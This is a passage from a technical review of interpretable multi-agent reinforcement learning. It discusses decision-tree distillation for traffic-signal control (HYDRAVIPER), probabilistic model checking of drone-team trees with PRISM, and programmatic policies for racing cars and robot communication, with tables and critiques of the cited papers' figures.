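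When the budget B is small, the initial tests leave UCB little or nothing to allocate. The printed algorithm starts by testing each of the 100 sets 2 ln B times, rounded up. For B = 5,000, that is 18 tests per set, or 1,800 in total, which leaves 3,200 to allocate. For B = 1,500, the smaller budget in the particle worlds, it is 15 tests per set, which uses the entire budget. In the traffic experiments, B was at most 1,000, for which the algorithm requires 1,400 initial tests, so those runs cannot have followed it within the stated budget.

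### Two traffic corridors

Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm in two of the particle worlds, cooperative navigation and physical deception, and on two real road corridors reproduced in the traffic simulator SUMO. The Cologne corridor has three junctions with signals and 4,494 vehicles in a morning rush hour. The Ingolstadt corridor has seven junctions and 3,031 vehicles in the late afternoon. Each agent controls one junction. Every 20 seconds it chooses a phase, which gives some lanes a green light. An episode lasts 125 of these steps, or about 42 minutes.

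The traffic teachers were networks trained for 500 episodes with MPLight, a reinforcement-learning method for signal control. All trees had a maximum depth of 4. The full budget was 5,000 training and 5,000 test episodes in the particle worlds, and 1,000 of each for traffic. The table shows means and 95% confidence intervals over ten training runs:

| World and score | Teachers | HYDRAVIPER | MAVIPER | IVIPER | Imitation DT |
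|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation, penalty (lower is better) | 122.67 ± 1.67 | 144.48 ± 2.67 | 144.35 ± 2.12 | 160.87 ± 4.31 | 221.19 ± 8.58 |
| Physical deception, defenders' reward (higher is better) | 8.19 ± 0.50 | 7.72 ± 0.53 | 7.74 ± 0.82 | 6.94 ± 0.52 | 6.27 ± 0.43 |
| Cologne, queue length (lower is better) | 18.94 ± 2.49 | 16.72 ± 1.51 | 25.85 ± 5.22 | 22.06 ± 2.91 | 137.67 ± 0.64 |
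| Ingolstadt, queue length (lower is better) | 23.01 ± 1.10 | 19.77 ± 1.51 | 24.26 ± 2.54 | 21.51 ± 2.13 | 169.43 ± 5.26 |

In cooperative navigation, IVIPER's trees incur a penalty 38.20 points higher than the teachers'. HYDRAVIPER and MAVIPER each remove 16.39 points of this gap, or 43%. More than half of the gap remains with either method of coordinating the trees, which suggests that much of it comes from the size of the trees. In physical deception, HYDRAVIPER and MAVIPER again perform equally well, and the intervals of both overlap with IVIPER's.

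Imitation DT produces queues about seven times as long as the teachers' in both cities, probably because the teachers' episodes contain very few traffic jams to learn from.

HYDRAVIPER has the shortest mean queues in both cities, and its interval doesn't overlap with MAVIPER's in either. MAVIPER has the longest mean queues of the three algorithms based on VIPER, so growing trees together brought no visible benefit. But it may have been no worse than growing them separately, because MAVIPER's intervals overlap with IVIPER's.

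### Running time and smaller budgets

For the timings, Chen and colleagues ran the programs one after another on the same machine. The last column is for a smaller budget, with 500 training and 1,500 test episodes in the particle worlds and 100 of each for traffic:

| Running time in seconds | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER, smaller budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | 2,445 | 21,189 | 206 | 181 |
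| Physical deception | 2,017 | 11,782 | 1,174 | 388 |
| Cologne | 33,841 | 37,504 | 13,652 | 1,865 |
| Ingolstadt | 75,928 | 58,676 | 11,264 | 6,462 |

HYDRAVIPER is about 100 times as fast as MAVIPER in cooperative navigation, but only 10 times as fast in physical deception, 5 times in Ingolstadt and under 3 times in Cologne. In Ingolstadt and Cologne, simulating the traffic takes a large share of the time, and better tree fitting can't make the simulation faster. Simulation time probably also explains why IVIPER is the slowest in Ingolstadt, since it plays separate episodes for each of the seven agents, whereas MAVIPER and HYDRAVIPER let all agents learn from the same episodes.

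The extreme ratio in cooperative navigation may have another cause. The full budget allows ten times as many training episodes as the smaller one, yet the run took only 14% longer. The budget is an upper limit, so HYDRAVIPER may have had few unimportant states to replace and left many episodes unused.

A smaller budget costs HYDRAVIPER little. These are the scores when all three algorithms have to manage with it:

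| Score with the smaller budget | HYDRAVIPER | MAVIPER | IVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation, penalty | 144.84 ± 2.12 | 153.66 ± 4.07 | 168.31 ± 5.52 |
| Physical deception, defenders' reward | 7.12 ± 0.84 | 7.36 ± 0.99 | 6.03 ± 0.70 |
| Cologne, queue length | 18.77 ± 3.69 | 28.91 ± 7.27 | 23.40 ± 3.53 |
| Ingolstadt, queue length | 21.87 ± 1.59 | 23.31 ± 1.44 | 27.23 ± 5.31 |

HYDRAVIPER is now clearly ahead of MAVIPER in cooperative navigation, where the two were level at the full budget. In the other three worlds, their intervals overlap. Retraining the Ingolstadt trees after a change takes more than 16 hours with MAVIPER at the full budget and less than two hours with HYDRAVIPER at the smaller one.

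### How the trees beat their teachers in Ingolstadt

In Ingolstadt, queues under HYDRAVIPER's trees are 14% shorter than under the neural networks they imitate, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. In Cologne, queues are 12% shorter, but the intervals overlap. Chen and colleagues did not test why the trees do better.

One explanation is that the teachers were not very good. The two corridors come from RESCO, a set of benchmarks for traffic signals. Ault and Sharon (2021) introduced it in *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control* and found that earlier learning algorithms were not robust on realistic junction layouts or with different assumptions about what the sensors detect. A network trained under such conditions may have learned to act poorly in some states, and a tree too small to copy that behavior can perform better without it.

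The selection step probably helps too. HYDRAVIPER grows 100 sets of trees and keeps the one with the shortest queues in its tests. Each set departs from the teachers in a slightly different way, and testing favours the sets whose differences happen to be improvements. The teachers didn't go through a comparable selection. Choosing the best of 100 saved versions of the teacher networks on the same test episodes would show how much of the advantage comes from selection.

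Such gains are uncommon. Only one of the nine single-agent trees in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* outscored its teacher. IVIPER's mean queue in Ingolstadt was also shorter than the teachers', though the difference was within the margin of error. This again suggests that the gains come from these particular teachers rather than from HYDRAVIPER.

### Why growing trees together did not help with traffic

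Chen and colleagues say that MAVIPER fails to coordinate the junctions, but that doesn't explain the result. One possible cause is MAVIPER's filter. With the setting that Milani and colleagues used, it drops every state that two or more trees mispredict, so larger teams lose more data. But team size cannot be the whole explanation, because MAVIPER also did badly in Cologne, which has only three signals, as many agents as cooperative navigation.

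The kind of data the filter removes may matter more. Several trees are most likely to be wrong at once when traffic is heavy and unusual, and a bad choice of phase in these states leaves a queue that takes many steps to clear. In cooperative navigation, by contrast, an agent that has moved the wrong way can usually turn round at the next step. A correct phase at one junction also helps the drivers waiting there even if the neighbouring signals are in the wrong phase, so discarding the example loses useful training data.

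Running MAVIPER on the two corridors with the filter switched off would test this directly. Chen and colleagues tried six combinations of training and test budgets in each city, and MAVIPER had the longest mean queues of the three algorithms in nine of the twelve cases.

### Which parts of HYDRAVIPER matter

In an ablation on cooperative navigation and Cologne, Chen and colleagues replaced the team weights and the shared training set with IVIPER's separate sampling for each agent. Performance fell in both environments and at both budgets, though by less in Cologne, where results vary more by chance. This is good evidence that coordinating agents through the training data works. The ablation can't separate the effects of considering joint mistakes, averaging the Q-functions and giving all agents the same states, because it changed all three at once.

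The effect of the two methods for saving episodes is less clear. Removing both made the trees worse, but either one alone was usually enough. The exception was cooperative navigation at the smaller budget, where the trees did worse with only one. In Cologne at the smaller budget, results varied widely between runs when HYDRAVIPER had team weights but neither method. Chen and colleagues conclude that the main benefit is more stable training when episodes are scarce.

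### Splitting large teams

HYDRAVIPER has to try every joint action to find the worst one, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. The seven signals in Ingolstadt have 1,944 joint actions, and twenty signals with three phases each would have about 3.5 billion. For larger teams, HYDRAVIPER therefore divides the agents into clusters and calculates a separate team weight for each cluster.

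It represents the agents as points in a network, in which a stronger link means that two agents matter more to each other. A standard program called METIS then cuts the network into clusters of roughly equal size so that the cut links are as weak as possible. Equal size is important because a cluster with six of the seven signals would save very little. The links can simply follow the road map. Alternatively, HYDRAVIPER can measure the influence of agent i on agent j from the critic:

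δᵢⱼ = average over recorded states of [ Qⱼ(x, a*) − min Qⱼ(x, aᵢ, a*₋ᵢ) ],

where a* stands for the actions of all teachers and the minimum runs over agent i's actions. This is how much agent j can lose if agent i alone makes its worst choice. The strength of the link is the average of δᵢⱼ and δⱼᵢ, which hides cases where the influence runs mostly one way.

Splitting the Ingolstadt signals into a group of four and a group of three left at most 72 joint actions in the larger group. The smaller one then has 1,944/72 = 27, so HYDRAVIPER has to check 99 combinations per state instead of 1,944. Chen and colleagues compared several ways of splitting them at the full budget:

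| Method | Running time in seconds |
|---|---|
| No split | 11,264 |
| Random groups | 6,926 |
| Neighbouring signals, divided by hand | 6,731 |
| METIS on the road map | 6,026 |
| METIS on the critic's influence values | 6,068 |
| K-means, a general clustering method, on the influence values | 8,538 |

METIS reduced the running time by up to 47%, and the queues stayed about as short as they were without splitting the signals into groups. Grouping by influence values gave the best result, in some cases by putting signals together that are not next to each other on the road. Results with random groups varied widely from run to run. K-means was slower because it sometimes put six signals in one group and left the seventh alone.

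Clusters bring back part of the problem that HYDRAVIPER is meant to solve. All the trees still play together during training, but each cluster's weights are calculated as if the agents outside it follow their teachers, and the final selection tests each cluster alongside teachers in the others. Two clusters could therefore do well separately and badly together, just as two IVIPER trees can. This did not happen with seven traffic signals, but a city has many more. Chen and colleagues believe that seven is the largest coordinated team to which anyone had applied interpretable multi-agent reinforcement learning by 2025, while MPLight has controlled 2,510 signals in simulation. The cluster with the fewest unimportant states also determines how many new training episodes are collected for all clusters, so at that scale, one cluster among hundreds in which nearly every state matters could nearly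 stop data collection.

### Tree depth and readability

Chen and colleagues also varied the maximum tree depth from 2 to 5, using the smaller budget. Trees of depth 4 did best in all four worlds, although in cooperative navigation they were only slightly better than trees of depth 5.

The shallow trees do poorly because an agent has to account for three targets and two teammates, and a tree of depth 2 has only three tests. The result for depth 5 is more surprising, since a deeper tree can represent everything that a shallower one can. Chen and colleagues suspect that the smaller budget does not supply enough data to coordinate trees of that size. The 500 training episodes contain 12,500 states, or about 390 for each of the 32 leaves. That would be enough for many classification tasks, but here resampling concentrates on a minority of the states, and the trees have to match one another as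 well as their teachers. If the explanation is right, depth 5 should overtake depth 4 at the full budget. Until someone tests this, the results support depth 4 as a good choice only for small budgets.

One of the published trees, with ten tests and eleven leaves, controls a junction in Ingolstadt. Each test compares the number of vehicles queueing for a particular movement with a threshold. The root test checks whether at least two vehicles are waiting to turn left out of the side street. If so, the tree mostly serves the side street. Otherwise, it mostly serves north–south traffic on the main road. Four of the ten tests check this same queue against different thresholds.

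Chen and colleagues call the tree intuitively sensible and expect traffic engineers to be able to follow and supervise it. However, they measured only performance and the computation required, and assumed small trees are readable without testing them on anyone. They acknowledge that a user study would be needed to show whether the trees help people understand the policies. The question matters in practice for traffic control. In the doctoral thesis that includes HYDRAVIPER, *Rethinking the Design of Human-Centric AI Systems for Deployment in Transportation*, Chen (2025) observes that most of the leading algorithms in AI research on transport have never been used outside simulation, and names the need for understandable and safe algorithms as one of four obstacles.

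## Large trees used to check a drone team formally

Software can check some trees that are too large for people to read. Bastani and colleagues did this for a tree that controlled a single paddle in simplified Pong, and found that checking a tree scales far better than checking a neural network. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) applied the idea to teams of three, five and seven simulated drones. In its main experiment, each of the five drones has a tree with about 1,800 tests, whereas a HYDRAVIPER tree of depth 4 has at most 15.

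Their method has four stages:

1. Calculate a set of meaningful features from the raw data about each drone.
2. Train a tree on these features to imitate each drone's network.
3. Translate the trees into a mathematical model of the team.
4. Let a program called PRISM calculate how likely certain events are in that model, such as a collision, and compare the results with set limits.

They then simulate the original networks to see whether the results hold for them too.

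### The drones and their messages

The drones move on a 20 × 20 grid and have 200 steps to capture three stationary targets. At each step, a drone can stay still or move one cell up, down, left or right. It observes its own position and velocity but detects targets only within two cells. The team earns 10 points for each target and another 100 for capturing all three, and loses 1 point for each collision and 0.01 for each step.

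Every drone also sends a message to the drones within eight cells. Its network produces a list of numbers, finds the nearest entry in a learned table of 128, and sends only that entry's index. An earlier paper on a similar task, Farooq and Iqbal's *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026), used a table of 16 entries, in which groups of entries corresponded to themes such as finding a target or avoiding an obstacle.

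Farooq and Iqbal compared these teachers with two other kinds, TarMAC and CommNet, whose messages are lists of continuous numbers:

| Teachers | Task success | Fidelity of the trees | Properties met | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from a table | 73.8% | 97.9% | 16 of 18 | 52 minutes |
| TarMAC | 71.8% | 86.3% | 14 of 18 | 3 hours 12 minutes |
| CommNet | 70.2% | 84.7% | 13 of 18 | 2 hours 48 minutes |

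PRISM needs a finite number of possible messages, so the researchers sorted the continuous ones into 128 clusters. The clustering doesn't explain the lower fidelity, because trees trained on the original numbers reached only 85.1%. Continuous messages seem to be hard to capture with single-threshold tests. Engineers can therefore make a team easier to check by choosing how its members communicate, here with no apparent loss in task success.

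### Fidelity and the size of the trees

Farooq and Iqbal fit the trees with CART on 100,000 recorded states and actions and measure fidelity on another 20,000. The method is much like Imitation DT with better features. The fidelity figures may therefore not hold in states that only a team of trees would reach.

The features matter a great deal. These are the results for five drones and trees of depth 15:

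| Features available to the tree | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| 14 raw observations | 78.2% |
| Plus spatial features, such as distances to targets and other drones | 89.4% |
| Plus communication features, such as the messages received | 94.7% |
| Plus task features, such as which targets the team has captured | 97.9% |

Part of the improvement comes from information that the raw observations lack. They don't include the messages, for instance, which the network uses.

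The most common test, making up 18% of the total, uses the distance to the nearest target. The model calculates this distance from the true target positions, but a real drone detects a target only within two cells. Beyond that range, it cannot evaluate the test unless its teammates' messages reveal the target's position. The trees are therefore suitable for analysing the networks, but they would need different features to fly the drones.

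With all 50 features, fidelity for five drones rises with depth, but the last few levels add little:

| Maximum depth | Tests per tree | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Not reported | 91.2% |
| 12 | Not reported | 95.4% |
| 15 | About 1,800 | 97.9% |
| 20 | About 4,200 | 98.3% |

Increasing the tree depth from 15 to 20 more than doubles the number of tests and makes the process 71% slower, for a gain of 0.4 percentage points.

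Larger teams are harder to imitate. The last column below assumes that the trees make their mistakes independently:

| Drones | Depth | Fidelity of each tree | Steps at which all trees match their networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 98.2% | 95% |
| 5 | 15 | 97.9% | 90% |
| 7 | 15 | 96.8% | 80% |

Fidelity falls by only 0.3 percentage points from three drones to five, partly because the five-drone trees are deeper. At depth 12, the same depth as the three-drone trees, the five-drone trees reach only 95.4% fidelity, a drop of 2.8 points.

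### How a model checker calculates a probability

In probabilistic model checking, as the PRISM manual describes it, a program takes a precise mathematical model of a system and a formal statement of a property, and works out whether the model has that property. The models here are discrete-time Markov chains, which consist of a list of states and the probability of moving from each state to any other in one step.

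Suppose that two drones are close together. In this invented example, at each step they separate safely with probability 0.90, stay close with probability 0.09 and collide with probability 0.01. If p is the probability that they eventually collide, then

p = 0.01 + 0.09p,

which gives p = 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1%. A model checker solves equations like this for all the states at once. Simulating 100 such encounters would show no collision at all about a third of the time, so testing could easily miss that the risk is above 1%. The calculation does not depend on luck in this way, but its result is only as good as the probabilities in the model.

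Farooq and Iqbal write their collision property as

P≤0.01 [ ◇ collision ].

The symbol ◇ means "at some point", and P≤0.01 means "with a probability of at most 1%", so the formula requires a probability of at most 1% that any two drones occupy the same cell at some point in the 200 steps. PRISM detects a collision between two drones by checking whether x₁ = x₂ and y₁ = y₂. Other properties use □, which means "always". For example, P≥0.90 [ □ connected ] requires a probability of at least 90% that a chain of drones within message range links the whole team at every step.

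When a model has several starting states, PRISM by default counts such a property as true only if it holds from all of them. Farooq and Iqbal instead average over random starting positions. An average collision probability of 0.3% could come from a 30% risk in one starting arrangement out of a hundred and no risk in the others.

### Turning the trees into a model

The model describes each drone with whole numbers, such as its coordinates, its velocity and its latest message. The translation program rewrites every test to use these numbers. For example, "distance at most 3.5" becomes "squared distance at most 12", since squared distances on a grid are whole numbers and 3.5² is 12.25. The program would have rejected any test it could not rewrite, but it could rewrite them all.

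The model also allows for the trees' mistakes. If 94% of the validation examples in a leaf have the leaf's action, the modelled drone takes that action with probability 0.94 and otherwise picks another at random. This only roughly approximates the network, whose choices in those states are not random. When Farooq and Iqbal removed the randomness, the collision probability fell from 0.3% to 0.25%, and the same properties were met as before.

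A model of all five or seven drones at once would be too large, so PRISM checks for collisions one pair at a time. The probability of any collision in the team is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual pairs, of which there are 10 with five drones and 21 with seven. With three drones, PRISM could also analyse the whole team directly, which gave a collision probability of 0.10%, compared with 0.12% from the sum over pairs.

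The two drones in a pair also react to drones outside it, so the model must include how those drones behave. Farooq and Iqbal estimate this from 1,000 simulated episodes. They distinguish 48 situations by region of the grid, number of neighbours and distance, and count how often the other drones made each move in each situation. They do not say whether trees or networks controlled the drones in these episodes. If networks did, the calculation partly resembles an individual performance ratio rather than a joint one.

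The paper reports about 160,000 reachable states for each pair's model. That is also the number of ways to place two drones on 400 cells, so the count seems to omit states that differ only in messages or captured targets, which the model is supposed to track. The paper's description doesn't resolve this apparent mismatch.

### Sixteen of eighteen properties

Of the 18 properties, five concern safety, six concern progress on the task (which Farooq and Iqbal call liveness), and seven concern cooperation. The five-drone team met all the safety properties but failed one in each of the other groups. Its probability of capturing all three targets within 200 steps was 43.8%, below the required 50%, and its probability of dividing into different roles was 68.8%, below the required 75%.

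The count of 16 is inconsistent. One liveness property, counted as met, requires the team to capture at least three targets with a probability of at least 70%. The property counted as failed requires the team to capture all targets within 200 steps with a probability of at least 50%. These describe the same event, because there are exactly three targets and Farooq and Iqbal evaluate every property over 200 steps. The team either fails both and meets 15 properties, if the event's probability is 43.8%, or passes both and meets 17, if it is at least 70%.

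The same uncertainty affects the teachers. Their task success rate is 73.8%, but in separate simulations they captured all three targets in only 48.2% of episodes. Farooq and Iqbal do not define task success, and their earlier paper does not define its success rate either. In the reward scheme, "mission success" means capturing all three targets. If task success means the same thing, the two percentages should be about equal. Task success may mean something less demanding, or the two evaluations may have used different conditions.

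### Comparison with the original networks

To see whether the results carry over to the networks, Farooq and Iqbal simulated 10,000 episodes with five neural drones and measured six of the 18 properties:

| Event | Limit | Trees, calculated | Networks, simulated | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 | ± 0.09 |
| A drone violates the boundary | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 | ± 0.26 |
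| Drones always keep their distance | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 | ± 0.29 |
| Team captures at least one target | At least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 | ± 0.25 |
| Team captures all targets | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 | ± 0.98 |
| Drones coordinate a capture | At least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 | ± 0.68 |

All six differences in the table are larger than the margins beside them, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them, although Farooq and Iqbal say that the safety differences all lie within the 95% confidence intervals. The three safety differences are small in absolute terms, and the networks did better than the trees in all six cases. The calculated safety figures therefore slightly overstate the risk of flying the networks. Farooq and Iqbal did not simulate the other two safety properties, which concern deadlock and staying connected.

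The two events with the largest differences, capturing all targets and coordinating a capture, depend heavily on teamwork. Dividing 43.8% by 48.2% gives 0.91, the closest figure to a joint performance ratio available from the study, although one percentage comes from a model and the other from simulation. Differences in percentage points also make the rates of rare events look closer than they are. A rise in collisions from 0.2% to 0.3% is only 0.1 points, but it is a 50% increase.

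### Mistakes in crowded areas

Of the disagreements between trees and networks, 68% occur when a drone has three or more neighbours within message range. Farooq and Iqbal attribute this to the complexity of communication in those cases. Only 7% occur when another drone is within two cells, and they think this explains why the safety results carry over better than the others.

These percentages would be more informative alongside the share of time drones spend in such states. If drones have three or more neighbours 68% of the time, the trees are no less accurate in those states than in others. The 7% of disagreements that occur when drones are within two cells of each other amount to about 0.15% of all steps. If drones are that close at only 2% of steps, the trees are wrong on about 7% of those steps, more than three times their average rate.

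Crowding also makes the trees' mistakes less likely to be independent. Drones close together receive many of the same messages, so when one drone's tree handles a situation badly, its neighbours' trees may too. If each of seven drones' trees has 96.8% fidelity, all seven match their networks at between 78% and 97% of steps, depending on how often their mistakes coincide. If the mistakes often coincide, several drones depart from the networks' behaviour at once, where they most need to coordinate. The study does not measure how often this happens.

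### How strong the guarantees are

Farooq and Iqbal also give a formal bound on how much riskier the network can be than its tree:

risk with the network ≤ risk with the tree + H · ε,

where H is the number of steps and ε is the share of disagreements. With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreements, the second term is 4.2. A probability can never exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out, as they acknowledge. It would only begin to do so at a fidelity above 99.5%. To guarantee a collision risk below 1% when the tree's own risk is 0.3%, fidelity would have to exceed 99.996%. The formula also counts the mistakes of only one tree, so a team of five would need a term about five times as large.

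Their argument about the behaviour of neighbouring drones has an arithmetic problem. They assume that the estimate for each pair could be off by up to 0.08 percentage points, and calculate that 21 pairs could add at most 1.68 points. They write that this leaves the total well below the 1% limit. But the calculated collision risk for seven drones is 0.41%, so the total could reach 2.09%, more than twice the limit. Even for five drones, the 10 pairs could bring the total to 1.1%.

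The real error may be much smaller. The figure of 0.08 comes from a test in which Farooq and Iqbal halved the calibration data and measured how much the collision result changed. If that result was the total for the team, multiplying it by the number of pairs counts the same error many times, and the total for seven drones would be about 0.49%. But one such test does not establish a worst case either way. They make a similar slip about a team of ten, describing their estimated bound of 1.35% as approaching the 1% limit.

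Another figure, the reported 94.3% probability that the five-drone team stays connected throughout, conflicts with the paper's description of drones starting at uniformly random places on the grid. Two randomly placed drones are within the eight-cell range of each other only about 34% of the time. Any given drone therefore starts out of range of all four others in at least 0.66⁴, or 19%, of cases, so the team could be connected from the start at most 81% of the time. Either the starting positions are more restricted than the paper states, or PRISM checked a weaker property.

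The limits also need justification. Farooq and Iqbal attribute the 1% limit to *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (1983), an advisory circular from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The FAA summarises the circular as an alert to pilots about the human causes of midair collisions. In the latest version, *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022), the FAA tells pilots to watch out for drones but sets no limit on the probability of a collision. The 1% limit therefore seems to be the researchers' own choice, and it would allow one collision in every hundred missions.

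### Caveats and proposed remedies

Farooq and Iqbal are open about the main limitation. They check an approximate model of the drones, and they do not claim that its results always err on the side of caution. They list the trees' disagreements with the networks, the random actions in the leaves and the estimated behaviour of neighbours as the sources of error. The results also apply only to the starting positions and message range that they tested, and the method needs changes for teams of more than seven or eight drones. They propose several improvements:

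- Replace each estimated probability with a range, so that PRISM can calculate the worst case within all the ranges.
- State formal assumptions about how neighbours behave, such as sending a warning when another drone is near, and check each drone under these assumptions.
- Divide large teams into groups of nearby drones and check each group together.
- Monitor the drones in flight as well as checking them beforehand.

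They expect the first improvement to raise the collision bound from 0.3% to about 0.8%, with ranges 0.03 to 0.05 wide. That looks optimistic, because the median situation has 87 samples, which would make a 99% confidence interval around a probability of 0.5 almost 0.3 wide.

Model checkers can also treat other agents as players who choose their own actions. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) describes extensions of the method to games with cooperating or competing agents. Such a model could show what happens when one drone deviates from its policy. A Markov chain does not cover this case if it fixes every drone's behaviour.

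An exact conversion would avoid disagreements between the network and the tree. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) turns networks for single agents into equivalent trees with more complex tests. Checking these trees was 21 times as fast as checking the network in one simple control task and twice as fast in another. But with some earlier conversion methods, the tree can grow exponentially with the width of the network. A drone that combines its own observations with messages would also be a harder case.

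Real drones move continuously rather than from cell to cell, which makes checking harder still. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, by Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, proves that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a system controlled by a tree is safe, even if the system moves in very simple ways. Checking becomes possible if time is limited and divided into discrete steps, but this division weakens the guarantee for the real system.

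### Checking 1,800 tests and reading 15

PRISM can handle a tree with 1,800 tests because each state requires following only one path, with at most 15 comparisons and one action at the end. It follows that path for each reachable state and adds the result to its equations. The networks are harder to include because their memory consists of continuous numbers, which can take far too many values to list. The trees replace this memory with a few features, such as recent rewards and moves.

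Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting safety-critical subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes for human auditors by tracing the paths that lead to collision-prone leaves. They don't print any, so readers cannot judge what the subtrees reveal. Each one probably covers very little. A tree with 1,801 leaves needs an average of at least 10.8 tests per path, so 15 nodes are roughly enough for one path to one leaf. A subtree with several leaves would have to come from the bottom of the tree, and an auditor would also need the tests above it to know when it applies.

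The only published finding from such an analysis concerns the failed property about roles. In the parts of the trees relevant to roles, 27% of the tests use the distance to the nearest target and 18% use the number of drones in range. Farooq and Iqbal infer that the drones specialise when the opportunity arises, without a plan, and suggest adding a feature for each drone's assigned target. But they did not measure this property on the networks, so it is unclear whether the networks lack a division of roles or the trees failed to copy it.

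## Programs and rules extracted from robot teams

Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees relied on features that the researchers had worked out in advance, such as the distance to the nearest target. A tree can compare that distance with a threshold, but it cannot go through a list of targets to find the nearest one. A program can, as in this invented example for a delivery robot:

```
ahead = [r for r in teammates if in_front(r) and distance(r) < 5]
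if ahead is empty:
    advance
else:
    r = nearest(ahead)
    if distance(r) < previous_distance(r):
        wait
    else:
        advance
```

The first line loops over all teammates, however many there are, and keeps those that are in front and less than 5 metres away. The program then picks the nearest of these and compares its distance with the distance stored at the previous step. The robot waits only if the nearest robot ahead is getting closer.

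A decision tree would need at least 262,144 leaves to do the same. Finding the nearest of 19 other robots means ruling out 18 of them, and each comparison of two distances rules out only one. Every path through the tree therefore needs at least 18 tests, which requires at least 2¹⁸ leaves. If another robot joined the team, the program would work unchanged, but the tree would have to be larger.

### Searching with a neural teacher

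A good program is hard to find among so many possible ones. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, used a neural network to guide the search. Their algorithm, NDPS (neurally directed program search), produces controllers for a simulated racing car.

A person first writes a sketch that fixes the program's general form but leaves its conditions and constants open. The sketch for the car allows if-statements that switch between PID controllers, which are standard controllers that react to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The last two depend on earlier sensor values, so the language has one operation that reads an earlier value and another that adds up the last five.

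NDPS starts from a program that behaves much like the network. It tries programs with a similar structure and keeps the one whose actions differ least from the network's. That program then drives a lap, and the network labels the situations the program gets into, as in DAgger. The search ends when the reward stops improving.

One of the resulting programs controls acceleration with only two of the car's 29 sensors. If the car is almost exactly on the centre line, the program aims for an engine speed of 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, and otherwise for 0.40. The lap times show how much the teacher helped:

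| Controller | Easier track | Harder track |
|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| NDPS program | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Program found without a teacher | 2:07.09 | None within 12 hours |
| Program trained only on the teacher's own laps | None within 12 hours | None within 12 hours |

The NDPS program is 13% slower than its teacher network on the easier track and 45% slower on the harder one. But on four tracks not used in training, the programs finished and the networks crashed.

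Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, use "distillation gap" for the performance lost when a program imitates its neural teacher. One cause is that a network trained without regard to the programming language may learn behaviour that no short program can reproduce. Their algorithm, PROPEL, keeps the teacher close to what a program can do. It repeatedly adds a small neural correction to the current program, improves the correction by reinforcement learning, and searches for a new program that imitates the two combined.

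On the longest of five tracks, the neural controller crashed in 92% of the training runs, and so did the NDPS programs and VIPER trees that imitated it. PROPEL's programs crashed in 16%. However, PROPEL started from a slow hand-written controller that never crashed. It failed on several tracks when it started from a neural network instead, so some of its reliability probably comes from that starting controller.

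PROPEL can produce trees as well as programs. Its trees had faster median laps than its programs on all five tracks, for example 110 seconds against 147 on one track, but its programs did better on unfamiliar tracks.

### Choosing whom to communicate with

An agent in a team may also have to decide which teammates to pay attention to, and loops over teammates are especially useful for this. Inala, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Neurosymbolic Transformers for Multi-Agent Communication*, extracted programs that make this choice for teams of simulated robots.

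The teacher is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. At every step, each robot receives a message (a list of numbers) from every other robot, so a team of 20 sends 380 messages. Each robot gives every message it receives an attention weight between 0 and 1 and uses the weighted average of the messages to choose its movement. The weights are soft, meaning they can be tiny but never exactly zero, so no message can be left out.

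Inala and colleagues reduce the number of messages as follows:

1. Train the transformer team by reinforcement learning for 10,000 episodes.
2. Record 300 episodes played by the trained team.
3. Search for a short program that selects a few teammates for each robot while keeping the robots' actions close to the recorded ones.
4. Set the attention weights of all other teammates to zero and rescale the rest to add up to 1.
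5. Retrain the network for 1,000 episodes with the program in place.

All robots run the same program and the same network. With two rules in the program, 20 robots exchange 40 messages per step.

### The rule language and a learned program

Each rule selects one teammate and has one of two forms:

```
argmax(map(F, filter(B, list)))
random(filter(B, list))
```

`filter` keeps the robots in the list that meet condition B. In the first form, `map` gives each remaining robot a score F, and `argmax` selects the one with the highest score. The second form picks one of the remaining robots at random. B consists of one or more inequalities joined by "and" or "or", and F is a weighted sum of features such as distances and angles.

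In one task, two groups of robots start on opposite sides and have to pass each other. The algorithm found this program, in which d is the distance to another robot and θ is its direction in radians:

```
argmax(map(−d, filter(θ ≥ −1.85, list)))
random(filter(d ≥ 3.41, list))
```

Under this program, each robot requests a message from the nearest other robot whose direction is at least −1.85 radians, and from a random robot at least 3.41 units away. The minus sign before d gives the nearest robot the highest score. The first request helps robots avoid collisions with neighbours, and the second helps the two groups coordinate their routes.

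The program is short enough for a reader to check for weaknesses. Inala and colleagues describe the second rule as choosing a random robot from the other group, but the rule only tests distance. Distance identifies the other group at the start, when the groups are far apart, but may not when they meet in the middle.

The first rule excludes directions between −180° and −106°, about a fifth of the full circle. If 0° points right, as is usual, this wedge is at the lower left. It is behind robots traveling right but in front of those traveling left, which may therefore fail to request a message from a robot on a collision course. The network might still avoid the collision, but an engineer would know to test this case.

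Random choice spreads the work of sending messages. Suppose ten robots each need a message from any robot in another group of ten. Because they run the same program and see similar things, a deterministic rule might lead them all to ask the same robot. If they choose at random, the busiest robot gets at most three requests about 87% of the time.

### How the search works

The search gives each candidate program the score

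− Σ |a − a′| − λ · Σ (messages sent and received by the busiest robot),

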